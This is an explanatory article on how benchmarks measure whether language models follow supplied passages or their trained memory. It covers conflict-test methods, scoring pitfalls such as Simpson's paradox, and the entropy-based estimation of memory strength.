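# Comparing how faithfully language models follow evidence when they know different amounts

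## What do context-faithfulness benchmarks measure?

Context faithfulness is the tendency of a large language model to give the answer that the text in its prompt supports, including when that answer disagrees with what the model learned in training. The facts that a model learned in training and can produce without a text to read from make up its parametric memory. The context is the text in the prompt that bears on the question, such as a news article, a contract or a page fetched by a search tool. Context-faithfulness benchmarks pair questions with passages to test which of these two sources a model's answer comes from.

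In closed-book questioning, the model is given only the question, so its closed-book answer has to come from parametric memory. In open-book questioning, it is also given a passage. In practice, the open-book setting usually takes the form of retrieval-augmented generation, where a search component finds passages that seem relevant and the model answers with them in its prompt.

People want models to follow supplied text partly because what a model learned in training goes out of date. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, gave a GPT-3.5 model a passage naming Elon Musk as the owner and CEO of Twitter and asked who the CEO was. The model answered Jack Dorsey, which had been correct when its training data ended in 2021. Other tasks are about the document itself, so the model's memory is irrelevant even when it is accurate. For example,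 no model has learned a client's confidential case file in training. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of frontier models, includes faithfulness tests for legal work, in which a model should abstain if the case materials are incomplete and notice when two documents contradict each other.

A context-memory conflict occurs when the context contradicts the model's parametric memory. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) separates this from intra-memory conflict, in which contradictory versions of a fact in the training data make the model's own answer uncertain. Facts that change over time are a typical cause of intra-memory conflict. Passages were also least effective at changing models' answers about these facts, which is a problem because they are the ones that most often need correcting.

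### One conflict test, step by step

*Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its procedure with a question about how many episodes there are in season 4 of the television drama *Chicago Fire*. The model first answers closed-book, in one sentence, and replies that there are 23. This reply is its memory answer, which need not be true. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with much the same design, kept questions that a model got wrong, on the grounds that the weights store wrong answers too. It dropped only the questions to which the model replied that it did not know, because then there is no memory answer for a passage to contradict.

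To create a passage supporting a different answer, ChatGPT changes the number of episodes in the model's sentence to 15 and rewords the result as "season 4 of Chicago Fire consists of a total of 15 episodes". A natural language inference model, which judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, must then confirm that the altered statement contradicts the memory answer and that the reworded evidence means the same as the altered statement. The number 15 must also be absent from the model's answers to other phrasings of the question. Otherwise the passage might support an answer the model already gives to some phrasings. If ChatGPT fails to produce usable evidence in five further attempts, the question is dropped. Li and colleagues started with 1,667 items from Natural Questions, a widely used set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and had 1,171 left for GPT-4.

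The model then gets the question again, this time with the evidence, and an instruction to choose an option "according to the given information". The options are the memory answer (23), the context answer (15) and "uncertain". Once the model has gone through all the questions, the researchers count the replies of each type, f_m, f_c and f_u, and divide by the total:

R_m = f_m / (f_m + f_c + f_u)

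R_c = f_c / (f_m + f_c + f_u)

R_u = f_u / (f_m + f_c + f_u)

R_m is the share of replies that give the model's memorized answer, R_c the share that follow the context and R_u the share that are uncertain. On the 1,171 questions, GPT-4's R_m was 50.0%, its R_c 48.0% and its R_u 2.0%, which correspond to 586 memory answers, 562 context answers and 23 uncertain replies.

Some studies report a single number instead of these three. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) introduced the memorization ratio, which in the same notation is f_m / (f_m + f_c). It leaves out every reply that is neither the memory answer nor the context answer. For example, in the experiment by Li and colleagues, Claude 3.5 kept its memory answer on 2.0% of the Natural Questions items, gave the context answer on 56.4% and chose "uncertain" on 41.6%. Its memorization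 ratio is about 3.4%, which looks like near-perfect faithfulness even though the model followed the evidence on little more than half of the items.

Multiple choice makes scoring easier, because a free reply can mention both answers, and a program then cannot easily tell which one the model chose. Li and colleagues cite 92% to 96% agreement between the two formats for three models. But the order of the options can change the result. With a single sentence of evidence on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions that includes many about obscure subjects, LLaMA2-7B kept its memory answer 0.4% of the time when that option came first and 59.4% when the context answer came first. GPT-4's memory-answer ratio on Natural Questions hardly changed with the order. A memory-answer ratio therefore describes a model under one test format, and for some models it depends mostly on that format.

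### Swapped names and generated passages

A language model wrote the sentence that serves as the *Chicago Fire* evidence, while the older method edits a real passage. Longpre and colleagues wrote a program that takes a question, its answer and a passage containing that answer, and replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with a different answer. In their example, a passage about the First World War originally said that the United States declared war on Germany, and the edited version says Taiwan. A model that follows the context should answer Taiwan. In the standard version, the program picks the replacement at random from answers of the same type in the same dataset, where the types are people, dates, numbers, organisations and places.

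Swapping names takes little effort, even at scale, but makes some passages less fluent. The researchers graded samples by hand and found 84% of the swapped passages fluent, against 98% of the originals. They tested mainly T5, a text-generating model they had further trained to answer questions, and kept only questions it answered correctly from the unaltered passage. After the swap, a T5 model trained on Natural Questions still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on NewsQA, which contains questions about news stories, did so up to 75% of the time. Many of the remaining replies matched neither name. "Memory" in these experiments meant, to a large extent, answers that had appeared in the model's question-answering training. For the Natural Questions model, the memorization ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in that training and 1.5% on questions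 whose answers had not.

Xie and colleagues suspected that models fail to follow edited passages partly because of the word swaps themselves. One of their edited passages calls London the capital of the USA and places the Washington Monument there. ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C., and everything in the sentence except the swapped word points to that answer. They therefore had ChatGPT write the contrary passage from scratch. If a model's closed-book answer named Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, ChatGPT would write a plausible paragraph supporting Jeff Dean. An inference model checked that the paragraph supported the new answer. Xie and colleagues also showed each model the background it had written for its own memory answer. They discarded the question if the model then changed its answer, which suggested that the memory had not been firm.

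The two methods gave very different results on the same models. With swapped names, the models often kept their answers from memory, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. They usually followed generated passages. When both passages in the prompt contradicted memory, the memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4, 15.8% for PaLM 2, and between 1.7% and 4.6% for five open models. Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which a model kept its answer from memory despite a generated passage. They attributed 34 of these to an ambiguous passage, a conflict with common sense or a question that revealed its own answer.

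These findings cover models from 2021 to 2023, but the contrast has held up in later work. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested small open models on facts such as capital cities and who wrote particular books. For the swap, the model read a single false sentence, then had to complete an unfinished copy of it. The coherent version was a paragraph of persuasive false evidence. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model still produced the true answer, averaged over six subjects.

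| Model | No conflicting text | Swapped answer | Coherent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 78.7 | 11.0 | 0.4 |

Researchers still use both kinds of material. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026), the newer model Qwen3-8B favoured the context answer on 88% of examples from NQ-Swap, which uses name swaps, and 98% of those from ConflictQA, which uses generated passages. The gap is in the usual direction but small. The scoring is also more lenient, since it is based only on which of two answers the model assigns the higher probability.

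However, models do not always follow fluent evidence. GPT-4 disregarded a coherent sentence on half of the Natural Questions items. Li and colleagues found that giving the same sentence twice cut the memory-answer ratio from 50% to 20%. On PopQA, the ratio was only 13% before any repetition. The presentation of the evidence, its subject matter and how much the model already knows therefore all affect whether the model follows it.

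### Passages that contradict, agree or leave the answer out

Conflict tests are the best-known kind, but a model that repeated whatever it read would get a perfect score on them. Benchmarks therefore often add passages that agree with the true answer, and passages that are on topic but lack the answer, where the model should decline. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) has 3,629 questions about dated news events, each with a true passage, a false one and an insufficient one, matched in length and written in the same news style. Each model also answers every question without a passage, which shows what it can answer on its own.

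The agreeing passage is mainly a check for prompts or training methods that make a model less likely to follow any text, true or false. Such a method would do well on false passages but badly on agreeing ones. Zhou and colleagues ran this check on prompts designed to make GPT-3.5 follow context more closely. With unaltered passages, the model's replies contained the correct answer about 91% of the time under those prompts and 92% under a plain one, so the new prompts did little harm. However, if the model could have answered correctly without the passage, a correct reply is weak evidence that it used the passage.

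When a passage doesn't contain the answer, a model can fail by answering from memory or by using something irrelevant in the passage. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the first failure with a passage that says only that Bill Gates was born in Seattle. Asked whether Gates founded Microsoft, GPT-3.5 said yes, which is true but not supported by the passage. The reply they wanted was "I don't know". On a small set of news questions, GPT-3.5 answered every question that the retrieved documents covered, but declined only 31% of those they didn't. That rose to 88% when the prompt presented the text as the words of a narrator named Bob, asked for Bob's opinion and added an explicit instruction. Xie and colleagues' results clearly show the second failure. Given only one irrelevant passage, ChatGPT replied "uncertain" 72% of the time, while Llama2-7B gave an irrelevant answer 92% of the time.

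*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) covers contradicting and insufficient passages and adds a variant in which the documents contradict each other. One insufficient item, which *Thomson* reproduces, gives 2009 figures for people who drove alone but only 2015 figures for carpooling. The question is which group was larger in 2009, and the model has to answer "unknown".

Benchmarks differ in what they count as success when the passage is false. FaithEval gives credit for following a passage that contradicts world knowledge. Lai and Huang score answers against the truth, so they count the same behaviour as adopting a falsehood. Either choice can be right, depending on the use. Zhou and colleagues state that they assume the context is reliable, which is reasonable for a company's own records but much less so for a page from the open web.

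The prompt's instruction also matters, because it specifies which source the model should follow. Lai and Huang compared a prompt that lets the model settle conflicts by its own judgement with one that asks it to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from the passage or abstain. On events from before its training cutoff, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 42.7% of the time under the own-judgement prompt and 74.8% under the checking prompt. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained. One question asked which caucus the US politicians Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form in 2021. Under the own-judgement prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered the America First Caucus whichever passage it saw. Under the checking prompt, it abstained when given the true passage and answered "Freedom First Caucus" when given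 the false one.

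## How can a model score better by knowing less?

Every model in a conflict test gets the same questions, but they are easier for models that know less. A passage is easy to follow when the model has no stored answer for it to contradict, but it often fails to change the reply of a model that holds an answer firmly. A model that knows little can therefore outscore one that is more willing to follow evidence but knows more of the answers.

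### The arithmetic of an overall score

Memory strength is how firmly one model holds one answer to one question, estimated without context. A strength group is a set of questions on which a given model has similar memory strength. The groups belong to the model, so a question can be in the weak group for one model and the strong group for another. Let w_g be the share of a model's questions that fall in group g, and r_g the share of those questions on which it gives the context answer. Its overall context-following rate is then

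R_c = Σ_g (w_g × r_g)

The shares w_g depend on the model's knowledge, and the rates r_g measure how often it follows context at a given level of knowledge. Two models can differ in either, and we can't tell which from R_c alone.

Take two imaginary models, L and S, and only two strength groups.

| | L: share of questions | L: follows context | S: share of questions | S: follows context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
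| Weak memory | 20% | 98% | 80% | 90% |
| Strong memory | 80% | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| All questions | 100% | 75.6% | 100% | 82.0% |

L's total is 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 70 = 75.6, and S's is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82. L follows context more often in both groups but scores 6.4 points lower overall, because the groups have different weights in the two totals. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

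The gap between the two totals can be split exactly into a part due to the shares and a part due to the rates:

R_L − R_S = Σ_g (w_L − w_S) × (r_L + r_S)/2 + Σ_g (r_L − r_S) × (w_L + w_S)/2

For the shares, this gives −0.6 × 94 + 0.6 × 60 = −20.4 points. For the rates, it gives 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 20 = +14 points. L's higher rates of following the evidence raise its score by 14 points, but its greater knowledge lowers it by 20.4. Averaging both models' rates with the same weights would put L ahead.

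The mix of questions can reverse the ranking here because the two models' possible overall rates overlap. An overall rate is a weighted average, so it always lies between the model's lowest and highest group rates, which are 70% and 98% for L and 50% and 90% for S. L would have scored higher than S if fewer than about 57% of its questions had been in the strong group. If L had followed context on more than 90% of questions in both groups, it would have scored higher with any mix. The mix would also make no difference if each model followed context equally often at every memory strength. So before attributing a model's low score to its knowledge, one has to check that the models differ in their shares of strong-group questions and that their rates fall as memory gets stronger.

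### Knowledge can also raise a score

L's knowledge lowers its score because the passages contradict its memory and the benchmark counts the passage's answer as correct. The same knowledge would help on other tests.

| What the passage does | Reply that counts as correct | Effect of knowing the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| States a false answer | The false answer | Lowers the score |
| States a false answer | The true answer | Raises the score |
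| States the true answer | The true answer | Raises the score |
| Leaves the answer out | "I don't know" | Lowers the score |

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) points out that the correct reply to a false passage depends on whether the question asks for the document's answer or the model's own. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026), a study of conflicts between languages, scored answers against the truth. Accuracy was highest on questions where the model's memory was correct in both languages, and lowest where it was correct in neither.

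When the passage is true, knowledge raises a model's score because the model can recall answers it fails to find in the passage. Suppose two models each find the answer in the passage on 80% of questions. On the rest, one recalls the answer 60% of the time and the other 10% of the time. They score 92% and 82%, although they read equally well.

When the passage lacks the answer, a model that already knows it may give it anyway. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) introduced PFaithBench, a benchmark that measures this. It has 3,344 items, each with one question and two nearly identical passages, one of which lacks the information needed to answer it. One question asks in what year Massachusetts first required children to attend school. The full passage mentions the beginnings of compulsory education "in Massachusetts in 1852", and the edited one leaves those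 words out. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage and to reply "I don't know" if it is insufficient. The researchers define internal knowledge leakage as the share of insufficient passages for which the model still gives the reference answer. They tested 39 models from seven families, and leakage rose with model size in most families.

One of their training experiments helps show that such answers come from memory, not lucky guesses. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B only on items with sufficient passages, after which it answered almost every question whether or not the passage supported an answer. It produced the missing fact 30.0% of the time on 791 passages with a true fact removed, compared with 1.8% on passages for the same questions with an invented fact removed.

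However, leakage accounts for only part of the failures to abstain. On questions with insufficient passages, Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning switched on answered 59.7% of the time but gave the reference answer only 14.7% of the time, so about three quarters of their answers were wrong. Knowing less doesn't guarantee a better score on this test, because small models often fail it by guessing. Llama-3.2-1B correctly abstained on 51.2% of insufficient passages, compared with 70.8% for Llama-3.1-70B.

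PFaithBench also includes questions that come with both a true passage and a false one, and which of two Qwen3 models scores higher depends on which passage is used. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B gave the right answer from true passages 80.0% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the larger Qwen3-4B. With false passages, where the passage's answer counts as correct, the smaller model scored 43.6% and the larger one 36.9%.

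The reversal comes entirely from abstentions. Qwen3-4B replied "I don't know" 8.2% of the time when the passage was true and 22.1% when it was false, while Qwen3-0.6B's rate rose only from 5.4% to 8.0%. Both models gave the false passage's answer to about 47% of the questions they answered. The larger model's abstentions may have risen more because it more often recognised that the passage was false, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure what each model knew about these questions beforehand.

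### Evidence from conflict tests

Li and colleagues measured memory strength by checking how consistently each model answered reworded versions of a question, then sorted each model's questions into four strength groups. In all six models, which date from 2023 and 2024, answers from memory became more common and answers from context less common as strength increased. The models also had different shares of questions in each group, with GPT-4 having more in the strongest and the small LLaMA3.2-3B having more in the weakest. These results meet both conditions for a distorted ranking.

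The table gives their results, in percent, for a single sentence of contradicting evidence.

| Model | PopQA: memory answer | Natural Questions: memory answer | Natural Questions: context answer | Natural Questions: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.4 | 7.2 | 92.8 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 1.1 | 3.1 | 96.9 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 7.7 | 26.4 | 59.9 | 13.7 |
| ChatGPT | 3.3 | 19.5 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
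| GPT-4 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 56.4 | 41.6 |

All six models held their answers more firmly on Natural Questions, which covers better-known subjects, than on PopQA. All six also kept more memory answers on Natural Questions. This comparison is useful because it holds the model constant, but the datasets differ in other ways, including how the false answers were made.

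GPT-4 kept its memory answer on 50.0% of the Natural Questions items and LLaMA2-7B on 7.2%, which makes the weaker model look much more faithful to the context. Part of that gap is due to the order of the options. When the context answer came first, LLaMA2-7B's rate rose to 22.3%, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Some of the remaining gap is probably because GPT-4 knew more that the context could contradict.

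The clearest evidence that a model can seem faithful because it lacks knowledge comes from Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*. They gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and recorded which city each model named. They did the same for five other relations, including who wrote a book and who founded a company. On some of these relations, small models almost never answered from memory. The researchers then asked the same questions without the false statement. On book authors, all the GPT-2 models and every Pythia model of up to 2.8 billion parameters had a recall of 0%. Their near-perfect record of following the false statement showed only that they had no remembered answer to give instead.

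Even the small models, however, gave the true answer a higher probability than a random wrong one at least half of the time. But chance would also give half, so in the weakest cases the model may not have learned the fact at all.

Fouilhé and colleagues also used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the share of memory answers tracked model size. The correlation is 1 if a larger model always gives more memory answers than a smaller one, and 0 if there is no overall tendency either way.

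| Relation | Average share of memory answers | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 30% | +0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 22% | +0.80 |
| Book's author | 18% | +0.81 |
| Company's headquarters | 7% | +0.77 |
| Company's founder | 7% | +0.81 |
| Country's official language | 58% | +0.43 |
| All six | 24% | +0.53 |

Even fairly small models know most capitals and official languages. Those with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of them when there was no conflict. These two relations have the weakest correlations with size. The correlation is much stronger for book authors and company founders, which small models often don't know. One would expect this pattern if larger models resist false statements largely because they have learned more facts, but six relations are too few to settle the question.

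The size of the effect also depends on how persuasive the evidence is. Averaged over the six relations, GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, followed the false sentence 90% of the time. Qwen3-Base-14B, which has over a hundred times as many, followed it 40% of the time. When a fluent paragraph supporting the false answer replaced the sentence, the figures were 92% and 96%. The smaller model lost its lead because a model that nearly always follows the context has high rates in every strength group, so the distribution of its questions among the groups hardly affects its overall rate.

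Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, studied two older model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, at sizes from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models were four times as resistant to false statements as the smallest, but twice as prone to copying arbitrary words from the prompt. Their resistance seems to depend on what the text says, which fits an explanation based on knowledge better than one based on a general insensitivity to the prompt.

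However, the trend with size varies by model family. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested models on statements presented as somebody's belief. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models tended to follow the context less often, and the smallest instruction-tuned Gemma followed it in almost every case. Instruction-tuned Qwen3 models of most sizes followed the context at a high rate.

### Making a model more accurate can make it less faithful

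Comparing models of different sizes can't isolate the effect of knowledge, because larger models also read and reason better. Testing a single model before and after a change comes closer. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with methods meant to get a model to state more of what it already knows. These methods don't retrain the model or add facts to it. Some edit its internal activations while it writes. Others, known as contrastive decoding, choose each word by comparing two sets of predictions, such as those of a stronger and a weaker model.

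In a test of faithfulness, LLaMA2 chat models received false facts in the prompt and had to combine them to answer questions. One prompt stated that Stan Lee created the television show *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the US is German. The task was to name the official language of the country where the creator's spouse is a citizen, so the correct reply was German. One unfaithful reply used none of the supplied facts, instead naming the show's real creator and giving English as the answer. Another named Stan Lee as the creator but said that the official language of the US is not German.

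The table shows three of the methods on the 7-billion-parameter model. Factual accuracy is the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, based on the probability the model assigns to true answers. Faithfulness is the percentage of questions the model answers according to the supplied facts after seeing three worked examples.

| Method | Factual accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 68.5 |
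| TruthX (edits activations) | 73.9 | 26.7 |
| ICD (contrastive decoding) | 69.1 | 50.1 |
| ITI (edits activations) | 54.7 | 51.9 |

TruthX raised accuracy the most and also lowered faithfulness the most. The researchers also looked at the probabilities behind the replies and found that every method made the words of the remembered answer more likely and those of the supplied answer less likely. But ITI lowered faithfulness by almost 17 points with practically no gain in accuracy on this measure. Some of the lost faithfulness may therefore come from interfering with the model's output in general, rather than from a shift toward remembered answers. Bi and colleagues did not run the same questions with true facts in the prompt, which would have helped to separate these two effects.

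Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide that check in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* by training a model. They used on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes its own answers and learns to match a larger teacher's word-by-word predictions. The student was Qwen3-4B, and the questions were about scientific papers. To test whether the student was using a paper, the researchers changed one fact in it so that the same question had a different correct answer.

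Training raised the student's accuracy from 49.0% to 52.4% on the original papers but lowered it from 44.5% to 39.2% on the altered ones. Accuracy also rose, from 48.7% to 51.9%, when the relevant passage was reworded without changing its meaning, so the student had not become worse at reading. It had become more likely to repeat its original answer after the paper was altered. Among questions it answered correctly from the original paper, it did so 35.8% of the time, up from 20.1% before training.

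The researchers then divided the questions into quarters by how strongly the untrained student preferred the original answer without the document. Training made the student repeat the original answer more often, by about 5 percentage points in the quarter with the weakest preference and about 20 in the quarter with the strongest. Because they fixed the quarters before training, the mix of questions can't explain the change, and the student did follow the document less.

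This trade-off can be avoided. When the researchers showed the teacher which words in the paper contained the answer, the student reached 60.6% with the original papers and 52.6% with the altered ones, both higher than before training.

### Models that don't fit the pattern

If knowledge were the only cause, the models that know most would always keep the most memory answers. Three of the six models that Li and colleagues tested don't fit this:

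- LLaMA3.2-3B had the weakest memory of the six but the second-highest memory-answer ratio on Natural Questions, at 26.4%.
- Claude 3.5 had strong memory but kept very few memory answers. It often chose "uncertain" instead, especially where its memory was strong, so strong memory can lower a context-following rate without producing memory answers.
- LLaMA2-70B kept fewer memory answers than LLaMA2-7B on Natural Questions (3.1% against 7.2%), though slightly more on PopQA.

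GPT-4's result is also hard to explain by knowledge alone. Its average memory strength was only slightly higher than ChatGPT's, but its memory-answer ratio was 50.0% against 19.5%. The mismatch is clearer on location questions, where LLaMA2-7B's memory was somewhat stronger than ChatGPT's, but it kept 9.5% of its memory answers and ChatGPT kept 19.6%. The type of answer also matters. ChatGPT's memory was stronger for dates than for people's names, but it kept its memory answer on 9.2% of date questions and 24.5% of questions about people.

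Post-training, the training that follows a model's initial pretraining, can raise or lower the share of memory answers. Fouilhé and colleagues compared post-trained models with the base versions they were made from. Averaged over the six relations, post-training lowered the share by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 in the reasoning version of Ministral-3, a family of small models from the company Mistral. It raised the share by 20.9 points in the instruction-following version of Ministral-3. On book authors, the share fell by 59.8 points for Qwen3-8B and rose by 61.6 for the instruction-following Ministral-3-8B. It is unlikely that one model forgot most of the authors it knew while the other learned them. All the models received plain text, without the chat formatting that post-trained models normally get, which may have affected the results.

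The prompt's wording can matter even more. Qwen3-14B never gave the true capital in place of the false one when the prompt ended in a plain question. The same model, with the same knowledge, preferred the true capital 95% of the time when the prompt ended with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of".

Models may give some memory answers by mistake. In one example from Li and colleagues, the evidence credited Michigan State University with a record 36 Big Ten football championships. The model repeated this correctly in its explanation, but then chose its memory answer, Ohio State University.

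In other tasks, there may be little conflict to measure. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models turn structured data about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. The researchers chose Kimi K3 as the grading model for its agreement with human graders, and it scored texts based on false data only 0.05 points lower than texts based on true data, on a scale from 1 to 5. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the grader, the difference was three to four times as large, so a poor choice of grader can make the conflict look more serious than it is.

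Li and colleagues conclude that the memory-answer ratio may not be a fair or sufficient basis for comparing models, and call for a metric that also accounts for memory strength. They don't propose a formula, but their results for date questions allow such a comparison. The table gives the percentage of memory answers in each strength group.

| Model | Weakest memory | Fairly weak | Fairly strong | Strongest memory |
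|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.8 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

ChatGPT's lowest rate is higher than LLaMA2-7B's highest, so no mix of questions could reverse the order. The smaller model really was more likely to follow the evidence, at least on dates. However, the groups are small, because ChatGPT's 217 questions and LLaMA2-7B's 174 are each split four ways.

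## How is memory strength estimated from repeated answers?

Li and colleagues sort questions into groups by memory strength, which they estimate from how consistently a model answers reworded versions of each question. A model that has learned a fact well should give the same answer to every wording, while one that is guessing will probably give different answers.

### The paraphrase-consistency score

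ChatGPT first writes seven paraphrases of each question. A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, checks that they have the same meaning, and any that fail are rewritten. PopQA builds its questions from templates, one for each type of fact, so the researchers paraphrase the templates instead. All PopQA questions about the same type of fact therefore share seven wordings, and one awkward wording can lower all their scores.

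The model under test answers each paraphrase closed-book, and Llama-3.1-8B sorts the answers into clusters. An answer joins a cluster if it matches any answer already there, and otherwise starts a new one. When asked who sings "Mary Did You Know", LLaMA2-7B named Mark Lowry for three wordings of the question and Brandy Clark for a fourth. Many artists have recorded that song, so answers can also vary because a question has more than one good answer.

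The memory strength of question Q is then

S(Q) = Σ_i (N(c_i)/n) × log(N(c_i)/n)

where N(c_i) is the number of answers in cluster i and n is the number of paraphrases. This is Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of outcomes is, with the sign reversed. The score is 0 when all the answers agree and becomes more negative as they spread out. With natural logarithms, which fit the intervals that Li and colleagues use, a split of six answers against one gives

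(6/7) × ln(6/7) + (1/7) × ln(1/7) = −0.13 − 0.28 = −0.41

The table shows the scores for some of the possible splits and the strength group that each falls into.

| Split of seven answers | S(Q) | Strength group |
|---|---|---|
| 7-0 | 0 | Strongest, −0.25 to 0 |
| 6-1 | −0.41 | Fairly strong, −0.5 to −0.25 |
| 5-2 | −0.60 | Fairly weak, −1 to −0.5 |
| 4-3 | −0.68 | Fairly weak |
| 5-1-1 | −0.80 | Fairly weak |
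| 4-2-1 | −0.96 | Fairly weak |
| 3-3-1 | −1.00 (just below −1) | Weakest, −2 to −1 |
| All different | −1.95 | Weakest |

Seven answers can split in only 15 ways, and no split scores between 0 and −0.41. The strongest group therefore contains only questions with unanimous answers, and the next group contains only questions with 6-1 splits. A single clustering mistake, such as treating "1912" and "April 1912" as different answers, can move a question from the strongest group to the next.

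The score is also slightly mismatched to a conflict test. Entropy measures the spread of all the answers, but a passage in a conflict test has to displace only the memory answer. A 4-3 split scores higher than a 5-1-1 split, even though the most common answer has more support in the 5-1-1 split. The memory answer also comes from a separate closed-book reply, so it could even be one that the model rarely gives in response to the paraphrases.

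Questions that a model refuses to answer have to be removed before the score is computed. If the model replied "I don't know" to all seven wordings, the replies would form one cluster and score 0, the same as a perfectly remembered fact.

### Sampling error

Seven answers are a small sample. Suppose a model gives its main answer 90% of the time, independently for each wording. The chance that all seven answers agree is 0.9^7, or about 48%. There is a 37% chance of a 6-1 split and a 15% chance of weaker agreement, so the same memory could easily be placed in any of three groups.

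The next table gives the chance that a model gives its main answer every time, for different numbers of wordings.

| How often the model gives its main answer | 7 wordings | 20 wordings | 50 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 70% | 36% | 8% |
| 90% | 48% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 21% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

An answer that the model gives only 65% of the time will match across all seven paraphrases in one case out of 20. For a full set of matches to be equally likely, the model would have to give the answer 86% of the time with 20 paraphrases and 94% of the time with 50. More paraphrases therefore help most at the top of the scale, where seven paraphrases can't separate a fairly firm memory from a very firm one.

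On average, small samples also make memory look stronger than it is. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) shows that entropy computed from the usual number of model answers is too low. The main reason, according to *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025), is that rare outcomes often don't appear in the sample. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its true score is −0.33, but the average score from seven answers is −0.24.

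*Complexity in animal communication* (2013) describes a standard correction that adds (M − 1)/(2n) to the entropy, where M is the number of different answers observed. This changes the score of a 6-1 split from −0.41 to −0.48. But for unanimous answers M is 1, so the correction is zero and doesn't help the strongest group, where the problem matters most.

Precision improves slowly as wordings are added. For a main answer with a true share of 90%, the standard error of the observed share is about 11 percentage points with seven wordings, 7 with 20 and 4 with 50. On the 1,667 items from Natural Questions, going from seven wordings to 50 would raise the number of answers per model from 11,669 to 83,350 and would require 50 equivalent wordings. The boundaries between groups would also have to change, because a 19-1 split among 20 answers scores −0.20 and would count as strongest under the present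 boundaries.

### The ceiling

No score can exceed 0, so the scores of models that know a lot cluster near that limit. For all six models that Li and colleagues tested, most Natural Questions items fell into the strongest group. The score can't rank the questions within that group, although some of the answers may be much harder to change than others.

This weakens comparisons between models, even within a single group. Imagine that model A gives its main answer 99% of the time on four fifths of its questions and 80% of the time on the rest, while model B has the reverse proportions. If each question is asked in seven wordings, about 95% of the questions in A's strongest group are 99% questions, compared with only 53% in B's. A would then follow conflicting passages less often than B, even if both models followed evidence equally often when their memories were equally strong. Grouping questions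 by this score reduces the advantage a model gets from knowing less, but doesn't remove it.

Taking more samples doesn't always solve the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. On average, 89% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The larger model's agreement was at least 80% in 77% of cases. But its most common answer was correct 48% of the time, slightly less often than the smaller model's 52%. These questions test reasoning more than recall, so the figures don't apply directly to memory strength, but they show that a model can score higher on consistency without knowing more.

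### Other measures based on repeated answers

Researchers have used several related measures, which differ in what they repeat and in whether they check the answers against the truth.

| Measure | What the model is asked | What is scored |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase consistency | Seven wordings, one answer each | Agreement |
| Semantic entropy | One wording, several sampled answers | Agreement |
| Accuracy over several questions | Four questions about one fact, eight answers each | Correctness |
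| Graded levels | One open question and one multiple-choice question | Agreement between the two |

Semantic entropy is the measure most similar to S(Q). Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compute it in *Too Consistent to Detect* from ten answers to the same wording of a question, sampled with some randomness. They put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, then calculate the entropy of the clusters. When the probability of each cluster is estimated by counting its answers, the formula is the same as S(Q) with the opposite sign.

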